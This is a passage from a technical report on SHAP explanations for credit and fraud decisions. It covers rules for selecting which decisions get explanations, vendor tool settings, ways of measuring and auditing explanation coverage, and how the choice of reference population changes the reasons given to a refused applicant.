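Sometimes the software cannot produce SHAP values for a model. DataRobot, which sells software for building and running models, lists several such cases in *Prediction Explanations overview*, including "blender" models, which combine the outputs of other models, and models with more than two possible outcomes. According to the same page, SHAP is available for all models in DataRobot's newer interface, so an operator has to check which version it uses. DataRobot also offers XEMP, a proprietary method that varies one input at a time. XEMP doesn't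 produce SHAP values, so a decision with only XEMP output should not count as having them.

### Every decision, or only the adverse ones

Computing SHAP values for every decision is the easiest rule to audit, because any decision without them then points to a fault. It also lets the operator compare refused applicants with approved ones, and answer a complaint without finding the old model and reference data. Applicants whom a policy rule rejected before scoring still have no values, because they have no score to explain, and a SHAP run may fail without anyone noticing. The operator also has more personal data to protect, much of which nobody may ever read.

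Many lenders would find it natural to explain only adverse decisions, because the people affected have the most at stake and US lenders have a duty to give reasons for these decisions. This rule leaves out everyone who got a favorable decision, including approved borrowers in the EU who may have a right to an explanation. If it covers only decisions recorded as "refused", it also leaves out people who got a loan on worse terms.

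Computing SHAP values only for refusals can also mislead a reviewer. Suppose high card utilization is the largest factor in 70% of refusals. A reviewer who sees only those values might conclude that utilization separates refused applicants from approved ones, even if it is also the largest factor in 70% of the approvals just below the cutoff. In fraud detection, the same rule covers blocked payments but not the frauds that the system let through, which investigators often most want to understand.

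The rule must also run on the final outcome. If it runs as soon as the model produces a score, it misses applicants whom a loan officer refuses after they pass the scoring.

### Scores beyond a threshold

An operator can instead select cases by their scores. This suits a fraud team that investigates only high-scoring cases, and it's easy to automate because the score is available immediately. But the score threshold may not match the cutoff between a good and a bad outcome.

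For example, a hypothetical lender refuses applicants whose estimated probability of default is above 40% and anyone with a recent bankruptcy. The last three columns of the table show which applicants would get SHAP values under different rules.

| Applicant | Probability of default | Outcome | Refusals only | Above 50% | Below 20% or above 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5% | Approved | No | No | Yes |
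| Ben | 30% | Approved at a higher interest rate | No | No | No |
| Carla | 45% | Refused | Yes | No | No |
| Dev | 90% | Refused | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Eli | 10% | Refused because of a bankruptcy | Yes | No | Yes |

Carla gets no values under either score threshold, although she is so close to the cutoff that a modest change in her file might have got her the loan. Ana, who has no reason to complain, gets values under the last rule. Eli does too, but his values explain his low-risk score, not his refusal. A threshold at 40% would include Carla and Dev, but the lender would have to change it whenever the cutoff changed, and it would still leave out Eli.

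#### SageMaker Clarify

SageMaker Clarify, an explanation tool from Amazon Web Services (AWS), lets an operator write an expression that selects which records to explain. According to AWS's *The EnableExplanations expression*, the software tests the expression against the model's output for each record and explains the record only if the result is true. One of AWS's examples selects records with a probability above 0.5, which is the rule in the table's fifth column. An operator can also set the expression to true to explain every record, or to false to explain none.

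The filter works on the model's output, so it can't select Eli based on a bankruptcy rule that runs elsewhere. The operator can get around this by sending an expression with an individual request. According to AWS's *Invoke the endpoint*, that expression overrides the one in the configuration of the endpoint (the running service that returns the scores). An auditor therefore needs the log of requests as well as the configuration to establish which decisions have SHAP values.

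The response contains a null for each record the software doesn't explain, or an empty object if it explains none of the records in the request. An audit script that counts responses without checking their contents would therefore overcount explanations.

This tool returns KernelSHAP values. A lender with a tree model might therefore filter out cases to save computing time, even though TreeSHAP would have needed very little.

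#### DataRobot

DataRobot's *threshold_low* and *threshold_high* settings produce the rule in the table's last column. The *Prediction explanations* page for DataRobot's Python software describes them as optional filters "to speed up computation". Every row gets an explanation if the operator sets neither. If the operator sets both, only rows with a predicted probability below *threshold_low* or above *threshold_high* get one.

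In that software, the thresholds apply to XEMP explanations. The SHAP method, *ShapMatrix.create*, takes only a project, a model and a dataset, so it has no threshold to set. For deployed models, however, the thresholds may filter SHAP values too. DataRobot's *Prediction Explanations for deployment* lists both thresholds among the general settings for explanation requests. Its entry for the lower one doesn't mention a restriction to XEMP, although the entry for another setting marks an option as SHAP only. The version 11.0 documentation has the same wording. An operator can check by sending a few test cases with scores between the two thresholds.

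In DataRobot's *API Reference*, setting the maximum number of explanations to 0 turns explanations off for XEMP, which is the default, but requests all of them for SHAP. An operator that leaves this setting at 0 when switching methods could go from no explanations to a full set, or the reverse.

Limits on the number of inputs listed can also leave an explanation incomplete. DataRobot's *SHAP Prediction Explanations*, from the documentation for version 11.1, says the programming interface returns values for the 100 most important inputs in each row and combines the rest into one number, *shapRemainingTotal*. The screen preview shows only five inputs. The overview page, however, says the *shapMatrices* interface returns values for all inputs. Combining the remaining values keeps the sum correct but can hide the effect of a group of related inputs. For example, if 30 monthly account balances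 each have a SHAP value of 0.05, together they add 1.5 to the score, but all 30 may be left off the list.

### Random samples and requests

When computing SHAP values for every decision is impractical, a random sample is the best way to learn how the system treats people in general. Every decision has a known chance of selection, so the results apply to all decisions, not just refusals or extreme scores. The sample is of little use to most individuals because their decisions aren't in it. It can also include few or no cases from a small group. In a 1% sample of 50,000 decisions, a group of 300 people would contribute about three of the 500 cases. The operator can avoid this by drawing a separate sample from each group of interest and recording each sampling rate. Software should select the cases, since a person choosing "typical" files will tend to pick the easy ones.

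Computing SHAP values on request takes the least computing time at the outset and fits laws that require the person to ask for an explanation. But it leaves out people who don't know they have the right to ask, missed the deadline or had no time to write. These may well be the people who most need help, and errors that affect them can go unnoticed because no one looks at their cases. The operator must still keep the records needed for recomputation for every decision, since it can't know who will ask.

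A lender with a tree model usually doesn't need to choose between these rules, because it can compute SHAP values for every decision with little computation. For a model that needs a lot of computation, a sensible compromise is to explain all adverse decisions and a random sample of the rest, and to store everyone's inputs so that people without an explanation can still request one.

### Learned approximations

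An operator with a neural network can also train a second network to predict the SHAP values. This is called amortization because it spreads the computation of one training run over many explanations.

FastSHAP, from Jethani and colleagues, trains this second network, the explainer, without using correct SHAP values. Each training step picks a case and a random group of its inputs. The explainer outputs a SHAP value for each input, and the software adds up the values for the group. It compares that total with the change in score when those inputs switch to the case's values, then adjusts the explainer to reduce the squared difference. This is the same regression that KernelSHAP fits separately for each case, but FastSHAP trains one network for all cases. For the applicant in the first section, who scores 4 points above the reference, a perfectly trained explainer would therefore return the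 same values as KernelSHAP, 2.5 for utilization and 1.5 for delinquency.

In tests on census, bankruptcy and news-article data, KernelSHAP needed between 1,200 and 2,000 model evaluations per case to match the accuracy FastSHAP reached in a single pass. For 1,000 photographs from one collection, FastSHAP took about two seconds, compared with 7.6 hours for KernelSHAP, but it first needed almost 12 hours of training. At those speeds, FastSHAP saves time overall only after about 1,500 photographs. For a second collection, the threshold was about 135. A lender with a few dozen disputes a year would gain little, especially as it would have to retrain FastSHAP each time it changed the scoring model.

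The explainer's raw values may not sum to the right total. For tabular data, Jethani and colleagues correct this by dividing the missing amount equally among the inputs. They prove that this brings the values closer to the true ones, but the corrected values can still be wrong. Suppose the total should be 4, and an explainer gives 1.6 for the applicant's utilization and 2.0 for her delinquency. The sum is 0.4 short, so the correction adds 0.2 to each and gives 1.8 and 2.2. The total is now right, but delinquency is still the larger factor when it should be the smaller one. An auditor who checks only the sum would miss any errors in values corrected this way.

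### Spending more computation on difficult cases

A learned explainer that is accurate on average may still be poor for particular people. In *Selective Explanations*, Monteiro Paes, Wei and Calmon (2024) try to find those cases and use more computation on them.

One proposed method offers two ways to identify cases where the explainer, a network that estimates SHAP values quickly, is likely to be inaccurate. One is to train the explainer several times (20 in the tests) from different random starting points and measure how much the resulting values disagree for a given case. The other is to train another network to predict the explainer's error. The operator then chooses what share of cases keep the quick values. For the rest, the method estimates SHAP values by sampling and takes a weighted average of these and the quick values. The weight depends on how unreliable the explainer tends to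 be for similar cases.

The additional computation uses sampling, so the results are still not exact. In a test on news data, with 32 model evaluations for cases with 58 inputs, the sampled values had larger errors on average than the quick ones. Averaging the two gave smaller errors than the quick values alone.

The method was also better at finding difficult cases in some datasets than in others. On census data, the average squared error was 0.014 across all cases but below 0.003 for the half that the method rated most reliable. On the news data, the corresponding errors were 0.032 and 0.025. Even so, giving the extra computation to 20% of cases improved the worst explanations in all four datasets, two of which were text.

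Monteiro Paes and colleagues use "coverage" to mean the share of cases that keep the quick values. Every case in their method gets an explanation, so if a supplier advertises "80% coverage" in this sense, it does not mean that 20% of people go without one. The explanations do differ in quality, though, so the decision record should name the method used for each.

Two lines of later work may reduce the need for such mixtures. Woodelf and Quadrature-TreeSHAP make direct calculation for trees so fast that a learned explainer would save little computing time. For neural networks, *Verified SHAP* (2026) computes lower and upper bounds that provably contain each exact SHAP value, then narrows them with more computing time. The gap between the first two bounds helps predict how long a case will take. An operator could use this to decide which cases it has time to finish, but would then need a plan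 for the people whose cases take too long.

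## Measuring explanation coverage

After a selection rule has run for a month, the operator can count the decisions that ended up with an explanation. Explanation coverage is the number of decisions with an explanation, at a stated stage, divided by the number in a stated group of decisions:

coverage = decisions in the group that reached the stage ÷ all decisions in the group

The stage is one of the five described earlier, from computable to delivered. The group might be all decisions in a month, all refusals, or all cases that one version of the model scored. Every decision in the numerator must also be in the denominator, so coverage for this month's decisions excludes explanations of test cases or of last month's decisions.

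Which decisions to count depends on the question. A US lender checking its duty to give reasons needs the share of refusals that have an explanation. According to Darapaneni and colleagues, a Colorado law re-enacted in May 2026 will require explanations of "consequential" decisions from January 1, 2027. Operators there will therefore need the share for those decisions too.

### One invented month

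An invented lender receives 100,000 applications in a month. It declines 30,000, approves 10,000 on worse terms than the applicant asked for, and approves 60,000 as asked. It computes SHAP values only for scores above the cutoff, a rule that SageMaker Clarify's filter could apply. (Amazon closed that tool to new customers on July 30, 2026, according to AWS's *Clarify availability change*, but existing customers can keep using it.)

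The lender declines all 26,000 applicants who score above the cutoff. It declines another 4,000 who score below the cutoff but fail policy rules, such as one on recent bankruptcies. The SHAP software fails on 500 of the 26,000 selected cases, leaving 25,500 with values. The lender stores the values for 25,000 of them and delivers explanations to 24,000.

| Group | Decisions | Computed (25,500) | Stored (25,000) | Delivered (24,000) |
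|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected by the rule | 26,000 | 98.1% | 96.2% | 92.3% |
| Declined | 30,000 | 85.0% | 83.3% | 80.0% |
| Declined or approved on worse terms | 40,000 | 63.8% | 62.5% | 60.0% |
| All decisions | 100,000 | 25.5% | 25.0% | 24.0% |

All twelve percentages are correct, and the lender could truthfully put any of them after the words "explanation coverage".

The 98.1% measures how reliably the software runs, which engineers need to know. It doesn't count the people whom the selection rule leaves out, so a lender that selected only ten cases and explained all ten would score 100%.

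The 80% figure is more informative for declined applicants. The remaining 6,000 received no SHAP explanation: 4,000 because of the selection rule, 500 because the computation failed, 500 because of storage problems and 1,000 because of delivery problems. Better software could therefore recover at most a third of the missing explanations.

The lender declined 4,000 applicants under a policy rule. If it told each of them which rule it applied, 28,000 of the 30,000 declined applicants (93.3%) received some kind of explanation. The lender should report that figure separately from the 80%.

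The 63.8% figure includes every approval on worse terms as an adverse decision. Regulation B excludes accepted counteroffers from adverse action. If applicants turned down 2,000 of the 10,000 offers on worse terms, a compliance officer might count 32,000 adverse decisions, and the share with computed values would be 79.7%.

Dates can also change the figure. A letter about a decision made on the last day of March may go out in April, so if the lender divides April's letters by April's decisions, the two counts cover different groups of people. It is safer to group decisions by the date they were made and wait the same time after each month, say 45 days, before counting the letters.

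Some proposals for real systems also involve more than one coverage rate. *Extended Empirical Validation of the Explainability Solution Space* (2026) recommends, for a fraud-detection system, SHAP values for every scored transaction and counterfactual explanations only for disputes and analysts' reviews. A bank that followed this advice would have 100% coverage for SHAP and much lower coverage for counterfactuals. If it claimed to "explain 100% of transactions", a customer with a blocked payment might expect to be told what would have let the payment through, which is what a counterfactual shows.

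### Is there a standard?

A search in October 2026 found no recognized standard for calculating explanation coverage and no published rate from a deployed system. Either may exist in private or paywalled documents.

The nearest match is the "Explanation Coverage Rate" in *AI Governance Metrics Playbook*, a free guide by Cavallo, a credit-risk model developer. It divides the number of decisions for which an explanation of the main factors is available by all of the model's decisions in the period. The target is 100% for models that make consequential decisions about individuals. This is one practitioner's proposal, and it measures the earliest stage, because an explanation counts if the operator can generate it on demand. The invented lender could report 100% if its software can explain each of the 100,000 scores, even though 74,500 applicants have no SHAP values.

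The international standards body ISO (2025) published a technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 6254, that describes approaches and methods for meeting explainability objectives. In the United States, item 2.9 on measurement in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) AI risk management framework, as reproduced by myctrl.tools, calls for the AI model to be "explained, validated, and documented". An operator could arguably satisfy that wording with one good document about the model, without counting how many decisions have an explanation. The wording may change, because the framework is under revision, according to NIST's *Measure*.

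Without a common definition, a buyer who compares two suppliers' coverage figures should ask for the counts behind them.

### Other things called coverage

Research on explanations uses "coverage" for several other quantities, and a supplier may quote one of these instead.

In one sense, coverage is the probability that a rule applies to a case drawn from a chosen distribution. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) explains a prediction with an if-then rule that almost guarantees the same prediction whenever it applies. In the paper's tests on loan data, one such rule was that a FICO credit score of 649 or less leads to the prediction "bad loan".

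In the earlier example of 100 invented past applicants, the lender declined only the 20 who had both high card utilization and a past delinquency. The rule "high utilization and a delinquency, so decline" is always right when it applies, and its coverage is 20%. The shorter rule "high utilization, so decline" applies to 40 applicants but is right for only 20 of them, so it would not qualify. If the lender gave the first rule to one declined applicant and told the other 19 nothing, the rule's coverage would still be 20%, but the lender's explanation coverage would be 5% of declines.

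Ribeiro and colleagues introduced the measure because people misapply explanations that don't state which cases they cover. In the sentence "This movie is not bad", the word "not" pushes the model towards a positive rating. A reader who sees this might expect "not" to have the same effect elsewhere, but in "not good" it pushes the model towards a negative rating. SHAP values have the same problem. Even if a lender has them for every decision, one applicant's values don't show which other applicants they would hold for.

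Like explanation coverage, the share of cases a rule applies to depends on which cases are counted in the total. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) divides the number of images to which an explanation applies by the number of images showing the behavior. Some explanations applied to a large share of the images showing one behavior, but their coverage fell significantly when the total included images of several behaviors.

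Coverage can also mean the share of cases in which a range or set of answers contains the true one. Conformal prediction, for example, is a statistical method that produces ranges or sets designed to reach a chosen coverage, such as 90%. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) applied this measure to explanations. It tested 90% intervals for the effect of single words on a model's output, using probabilities rounded to two decimals. With KernelSHAP, only 59% to 63% of the intervals contained the exact value. In that test, even if an operator had an interval for every word in every case, over a third of the intervals would have missed the exact value.

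The textbook chapter *Explanation Quality, Counterfactual Alternatives, and Prototypes* includes a measure closer to explanation coverage, called "counterfactual coverage". This is the share of denied applicants for whom the lender has a valid counterfactual, and the monthly target is above 90%. Both measures count people, but an applicant can have SHAP values and no valid counterfactual, or the reverse.

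### Counting from the decision log

To calculate a rate that someone else can check, an operator or auditor can work as follows:

1. Take every decision in the period from the decision log, and compare the total with an independent count, such as applications received minus applications withdrawn.
2. Reduce the log to one row per decision.
3. Join the explanation records to the log by decision identifier, and keep the decisions that have no match.
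4. For each decision, mark every stage yes or no according to the evidence. An empty result is a no.
5. Count the yeses, first for the whole group and then by outcome, group of people, channel and model version.
6. Draw a random sample and check it by hand.

The count has to start from the decision log because the store of explanations contains only successful computations. It would omit the 500 failed computations and the 70,000 approvals. Configuration errors can also leave such gaps. AWS says that an operator can create a service in SageMaker Clarify with a filter expression that is valid but gives an unexpected result, and that the error appears only when someone requests an explanation.

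The auditor should match explanations to decisions using the decision's identifier, not the applicant's. Otherwise, if somebody applies twice and the lender explains only one of the decisions, both will count as explained. Explanations that match no decision may come from tests or withdrawn applications. The auditor should report how many there are but leave them out of the coverage rate.

Duplicate explanations usually raise the coverage rate. Suppose the lender's overnight job restarted and wrote a second result for 600 of the 25,500 cases. Counting rows would then give 26,100 explanations for 26,000 selected decisions, or 100.4%, and the auditor would notice the error. With 300 duplicates, the rate would be 99.2%, which looks plausible but is still too high.

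Two applicants with identical inputs should be counted separately. Tolay (2026), in *Beyond Detection Accuracy*, found that more than half of the usable rows in a public dataset of network traffic repeated another row exactly, and removed the repeats so that the same record could not be in both the training and the test data. That makes sense for testing a model, but in a decision log it would remove decisions about applicants who have the same card utilization and payment history as someone else.

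#### Why a total needs a breakdown

The overall coverage rate can rise even when the rate within every group falls. The lender in the invented example declines 30,000 applicants in each of two months, some online and some in branches.

| Channel | Declined, month 1 | Delivered | Coverage | Declined, month 2 | Delivered | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online | 24,000 | 21,000 | 87.5% | 27,000 | 23,220 | 86.0% |
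| Branch | 6,000 | 3,000 | 50.0% | 3,000 | 1,440 | 48.0% |
| Both | 30,000 | 24,000 | 80.0% | 30,000 | 24,660 | 82.2% |

Coverage fell in both channels, but the total rose by 2.2 points because more people applied online, where coverage is higher. A manager who saw only the bottom row would probably report an improvement. The total also does not show that half of the people refused in branches received no SHAP explanation.

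Tolay's experiments, which used test data and not a deployed system, show how much the mix of cases can affect the share that is explained. One selection rule explained all traffic that the model classed as an attack, plus any other traffic with an attack probability above a low threshold. With the same XGBoost model, this rule explained 76.5% of cases in a test set with equal numbers of attacks and harmless records, and 97.4% in a test set with the dataset's natural mix, which was mostly attacks.

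Breaking coverage down by outcome can also reveal a group with no explanations. A simpler rule in the same experiments explained only predicted attacks. It covered about half of the balanced test set but none of the attacks the model missed, because the model had classed them as harmless. A fraud team using this rule would see the gap only if it later learned which transactions were fraudulent and used the log to calculate coverage separately for fraudulent and legitimate transactions.

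Breakdowns by age, sex or ethnicity require data that lenders often do not have or may not be allowed to collect. Channel, region and language are easier to obtain but are imperfect substitutes. Cavallo recommends scoring each high-risk system separately as well, because a good score for a whole portfolio can hide a system with critical gaps.

### Checking a sample

A log can show a stored explanation that is useless, for example because the values belong to another applicant. Checking all 25,000 stored explanations by hand would take too long, so an auditor draws a random sample, recomputes each set of SHAP values from the stored inputs, model, reference and settings, and compares the results with the stored values. Before drawing the sample, the auditor should decide how closely the two sets must match.

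Suppose the auditor checks 400 explanations and can reproduce 380, or 95%. Another random sample would give a slightly different figure, so the result needs an interval. The Wilson interval is a good choice for percentages near 0 or 100:

[ p + z²/2n ± z√( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the share in the sample (0.95), n is the sample size (400), and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The result is 92.4% to 96.7%. If the auditor repeated the exercise many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true share for all 25,000.

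The more familiar formula, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), gives a similar interval, 92.9% to 97.1%. But if all 400 explanations were reproducible, it would give an interval from 100% to 100%, even though some of the other 24,600 might not be reproducible. The Wilson interval would be 99.0% to 100%.

The auditor can use the result to correct the coverage rate. The lender stored explanations for 83.3% of declined applicants. If 95% of those explanations are reproducible, about 79.2% of declined applicants have a stored explanation that someone can verify, with an interval from 77.0% to 80.6%. The rates in the earlier tables need no interval because the lender counted every decision.

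The 20 failures may be concentrated in one model version. If 40 of the 400 sampled explanations came from an old version, and 18 of the failures were among them, only 55% of the sampled explanations from that version are reproducible, compared with 99.4% of the others. The sample from the old version is small, so its true rate could be anywhere from about 40% to 69%, but even the top of that range is poor. An auditor who expects such a difference can draw a separate sample from each version. To calculate the overall rate, the auditor then weights each version's rate by its share of the 25,000, not its share of the sample.

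The interval assumes that the sampled cases are independent. In one of Tolay's stability tests, the software made up to five slightly altered versions of each of 100 records. Tolay calculated the uncertainty from the 100 records, not the several hundred altered versions, because versions of the same record tend to behave alike. Similarly, in a lender's audit, 400 explanations from 80 applicants would contain less information than 400 explanations from 400 applicants.

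An auditor who checks only stored explanations can't find decisions that were never logged. To find those, the auditor has to start with records kept elsewhere, such as 50 complaints or refusal letters, and look for the matching decisions in the log.

### What explained cases show about the rest

Operators often combine SHAP values from many decisions to show which inputs matter most to a model. The usual measure is the mean absolute SHAP value, which is the average of an input's SHAP values, ignoring their signs. If the values come only from selected cases, the average describes only those cases.

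In the invented month, suppose an input has a mean absolute SHAP value of 0.9 among the 25.5% of decisions with values, and would have one of 0.2 among the other 74.5%. Its mean across all decisions is

0.255 × 0.9 + 0.745 × 0.2 = 0.38

A chart based on the explained cases would show 0.9, more than twice the true figure. The order of the inputs can also change. A second input with a mean of 0.6 in both groups would rank second on the lender's chart, even though it matters more than the first across all decisions.

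The distortion arises partly because SHAP values are additive, so a rule that selects high scores also selects cases whose SHAP values have a large positive total. With all 100 past applicants as the reference, the mean absolute interventional SHAP values across all applicants are 1.12 for utilization and 0.62 for delinquency. Among the 20 declined applicants, they are 1.55 and 1.15. Both inputs look more important in the declined group, and delinquency appears nearly three-quarters as important as utilization, compared with just over half among all applicants.

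*SHARC* (2026), a proposal for explaining banks' capital calculations, suggests running detailed SHAP analysis only for results that pass a threshold. It separately suggests averaging SHAP values into summaries for routine reports. Each strategy is reasonable, but a bank that averaged SHAP values only for the results that passed the threshold would get a summary of its unusual cases and might mistake it for a description of the whole portfolio.

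#### Reweighting

If every decision had some known chance of selection, the operator can correct the average by giving each explained case a weight of 1 divided by that chance. A case with a 1 in 50 chance then stands for 50 decisions. The corrected mean is

Σ(weight × absolute SHAP value) ÷ Σ(weight)

Suppose the lender keeps its 25,500 results, fixes the fault that caused the failures, and computes SHAP values for a random 2% of the remaining 74,500 decisions, which adds 1,490 results with a mean of exactly 0.2. The plain average of all 26,990 results is 0.86, barely better than before, because the random sample is much smaller than the set of selected cases. Weighting each original result by 1 and each new result by 50 gives a mean of (25,500 × 0.9 + 74,500 × 0.2) ÷ 100,000, which is 0.38 again.

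The weights increase the effect of chance. If the lender had sampled 1 in 1,000 decisions, each of the about 75 sampled cases would represent 1,000 decisions, and a few unusual cases could noticeably change the result.

Reweighting cannot help with decisions that had no chance of selection. Their weight would be 1 divided by 0, and there is no explained case to apply it to. In the lender's original month, nobody who scored below the cutoff could be selected, whether approved or not. However the lender reweighted its 25,500 results, they would still describe only high-scoring applicants. Tolay's missed attacks have the same problem, since only predicted attacks were explained.

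Without further assumptions, the lender can only calculate limits. If m is the unknown mean among the 74,500 decisions without values, the overall mean is 0.23 + 0.745m. An absolute value can't be negative, so the overall mean is at least 0.23, but the explained cases set no upper limit. A percentage has both a lower and an upper limit. If utilization is the largest factor in 70% of the explained decisions, it is the largest factor in between 18% and 92% of all decisions.

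Weights can also correct for some failed computations. If 1,500 of 2,000 selected cases from one model version succeeded and the failures were random, giving each success a weight of 1.33 makes up for the missing 500. But if the software always fails when a credit file is empty, people with empty files had no chance of an explanation, and weighting other people's results won't represent them.

Even a small random sample avoids these problems. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) used SHAP explanations for 100 test cases per combination of dataset and model, because each explanation took about 30 to 90 seconds. If an analyst draws those 100 cases at random, their average estimates the average for the whole test set, whereas the lender's 25,500 results cannot be used to estimate the average for its whole month.

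With a tree model, the lender may not need weights, because it can usually compute the missing SHAP values from the stored inputs within minutes.

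## Choosing whom the applicant is compared with

Two lenders that use the same model and explain every decision can still give an applicant different reasons for a refusal if they compare her with different people. Her SHAP values only make sense relative to the reference each lender chose.

The applicant to the invented lender has high card utilization (U = 1) and a past delinquency (D = 1). She scores 2, above the cutoff of 0.5. When she is compared with someone who has neither problem, SHAP attributes 2.5 to utilization and 1.5 to delinquency.

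Another person has U = 1 and D = 0, scores 0 and would get the loan. The gap between the applicant and this person is 2 instead of 4. Switching U changes nothing, because both people have high utilization, and switching D adds 2 points in either order. Delinquency therefore gets the whole gap and utilization gets zero. The leading reason has changed from utilization to delinquency, although the applicant and the model are the same.

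Both calculations are correct. One shows why she scores worse than a person with a clean record, and the other shows why she scores worse than an approved applicant whose cards are just as full. Kumar and colleagues relate Shapley values to social science research that found people usually explain an event by contrasting it with something else. *The Explanation Game* (Merrick and Taly, 2019) gives the example of a student who receives a B+ from grading software. Comparing the student's work with work that received an A− is more useful to the student than comparing it with everybody's work.

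### Five possible references

Merrick and Taly also prove that an interventional SHAP value computed against a group of reference records is the average of the values computed against each record separately. This makes it easy to try several reference groups with the 100 invented past applicants. Of these applicants, 20 have only high utilization, 10 have only a delinquency, 20 have both, and 50 have neither.

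| Reference | Records | Average score | Gap | SHAP value of U | SHAP value of D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 100 | −0.70 | 2.70 | 1.55 | 1.15 |
| Approved applicants | 80 | −1.38 | 3.38 | 1.94 | 1.44 |
| Approved applicants within 0.5 of the cutoff | 20 | 0.00 | 2.00 | 0.00 | 2.00 |
| Nearest passing records (one input different) | 30 | −0.33 | 2.33 | 1.00 | 1.33 |
| Fixed ideal profile (neither problem) | 1 | −2.00 | 4.00 | 2.50 | 1.50 |

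Utilization leads in three rows and delinquency in two.

Comparing an applicant with all applicants suits a developer who wants to know what is unusual about a case, but that group includes declined applicants, many of whom share the problems the explanation should identify. Merrick and Taly looked at a high-income borrower whom a model trained on data from Lending Club, an American loan platform, would have rejected. When the borrower was compared with all applicants, credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio each had a SHAP value of 0.00. When the borrower was compared with accepted applicants, the values were 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03, where the whole gap to be explained was about 0.23. The number of recently opened accounts had the largest value in both comparisons, so the choice of group could have changed a notice listing four reasons but not one listing only the top reason.

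Comparing a refused applicant with approved applicants better answers the question "why was I refused?", but many approved applicants may be in a very different position. *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (Albini, Long and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a customer with new accounts and no mortgage. Comparing this customer with the average approved applicant means comparing them with many homeowners who have long credit histories, which is little help to someone who wants a loan next year.

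Albini and colleagues, who worked at J.P. Morgan, therefore proposed comparing the applicant with the 100 most similar records that pass. They tested this on two credit datasets and one on wine quality. For up to 4,000 rejected cases per dataset, they simulated an applicant changing only the few inputs with the largest adverse SHAP values until the model's prediction flipped. They measured the size of the change by how far the applicant had to move in the ranking of all cases on each input. In all three datasets, comparison with the nearest passing records led to the smaller change more often than comparison with the training set or either of two general groups of cases with the opposite outcome.

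The test supports using similar records, but less strongly than it may appear. No real applicants took part. The nearest-record method also used a direction of change worked out for each applicant, while the other methods used one general direction per input, so some of its advantage may come from the better directions rather than the reference.

A group average can also hide large differences between its members. Merrick and Taly studied a model of hourly bicycle rentals. For a prediction of 210 rentals, the hour of the day had an average SHAP value of 3, which looks negligible, but only because positive and negative values mostly canceled out. In over 60% of the comparisons with single records, the hour had the largest SHAP value of any input in absolute value.

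The average is also uncertain if the operator draws only a sample of the reference group. A 95% interval is

average ± 1.96 × s/√N

where N is the number of reference records and s is the standard deviation of the SHAP values against each of them. For the hour of the day, 100 random records gave an interval from −36 to 15, so even the sign was unclear. The full test set narrowed it to between 0.0 and 5.1. The interval costs the operator no further model runs if it has kept the value for each record.

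### The Wells Fargo procedure

A fixed ideal profile is the simplest reference to run, since it is the same for everyone. Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, describe favorable values at or near the maximum as common practice. They worked at the US bank Wells Fargo and proposed the following procedure for finding the reasons for a refusal:

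1. Choose a reference point that the model would approve. It can be the same for all declined applicants or different for each.
2. Combine inputs that are strongly correlated into groups.
3. Divide the gap in log-odds among the groups with the Shapley formula, using that single reference point.
4. Give the groups with the largest shares as the reasons.

This is the B-Shap procedure mentioned earlier. It needs one model run for each combination of groups, so Nair and colleagues consider it practical for up to about 20 inputs or groups.

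The procedure works with any reference point, and Nair and colleagues do not prescribe one. Besides near-maximum values, they suggest a percentile of each input, such as the median. They also consider the point on the approval boundary closest to the applicant, which would show the smallest change needed for approval. But the lender estimates that boundary from data, so its position is uncertain. Using a different reference for each person may also be hard to explain to customers. Another option is to find the closest point by changing only the inputs that the applicant can realistically improve.

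Their worked example shows how much the choice matters. They simulated 50,000 credit card customers with 10 inputs, trained a neural network, and set the cutoff at a 25% probability of default. They then compared a declined applicant, whose probability of default was 29.4%, with a reference set at the 75th percentile of each input, whose probability was 1.6%. The explanation attributed 59.5% of the gap to credit age (time since the first credit product) and 31.2% to credit inquiries in the past 12 months.

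In log-odds, the applicant was at −0.88, the cutoff at −1.10 and the reference at −4.12. The applicant missed the cutoff by 0.22, but the procedure divided up the whole gap of 3.24 between the applicant and the reference. About 93% of that gap lies on the approved side of the cutoff. The percentages therefore mostly describe how the applicant differs from an excellent customer, and the reasons the applicant fell short of being an acceptable one could be different. The reference may also not resemble any real customer, because it combines percentiles that Nair and colleagues took separately for each input.

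### A reference near the approval standard

Shanklin and colleagues argue that a refusal notice should use a reference close to the cutoff, on the side where the lender approves. A notice has to explain why the lender refused the application instead of approving it, so the comparison should involve the standard for approval. One of the comparisons accepted in Regulation B's comments, with applicants at or just above the passing score, is of this kind. The notice is also meant to teach applicants where they fell short, and a comparison with someone far above the standard is less useful for that. Shanklin and colleagues note that the Wells Fargo procedure allows a reference near the cutoff, although its worked example does not use one.

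This is a good argument against the ideal profile, at least for notices to applicants, but it doesn't settle which applicants near the cutoff to use. A reference near the cutoff also has a weakness, because people who only just passed often have problems too, and any problem they share with the declined applicant tends to be missing from the explanation. In the invented example, everyone within 0.5 of the cutoff has high utilization, so utilization gets a SHAP value of zero. Yet the applicant could get the loan by paying down her card, even with the delinquency still on file. She wouldn't learn this if the lender told her only about the delinquency.

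Tree models cause a further difficulty because their scores move in steps. Two nearly identical applicants can land on opposite sides of the cutoff, with a fixed gap between their scores. Nair and colleagues think a lender cannot justify such a decision to the applicant, but they accept that the steps may be small in a model that adds up many trees, as most boosted-tree models in credit do.

### Two groups that only just passed

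Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, measured how much the choice among near-passing applicants matters. (Sudjianto also worked on the Wells Fargo procedure.) They used simulated credit records, so they knew the true formula for default risk and could compare the model's version with it. They did five runs of 300,000 records each. Each record had 15 inputs in six groups: revolving credit (mainly credit cards), delinquency, file age, recent applications for credit, installment loans and public records.

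In each run they trained a boosted-tree model on 100,000 records and set the cutoff to decline the riskiest 20% of applicants. The possible references were the 2,199 to 2,564 passing applicants within 0.3 of the cutoff in log-odds. They then explained 400 refusals per run, once using 50 references drawn at random from this band and once using the 50 most similar to the declined applicant, with similarity measured by the number of trees in which the two fell in the same leaf.

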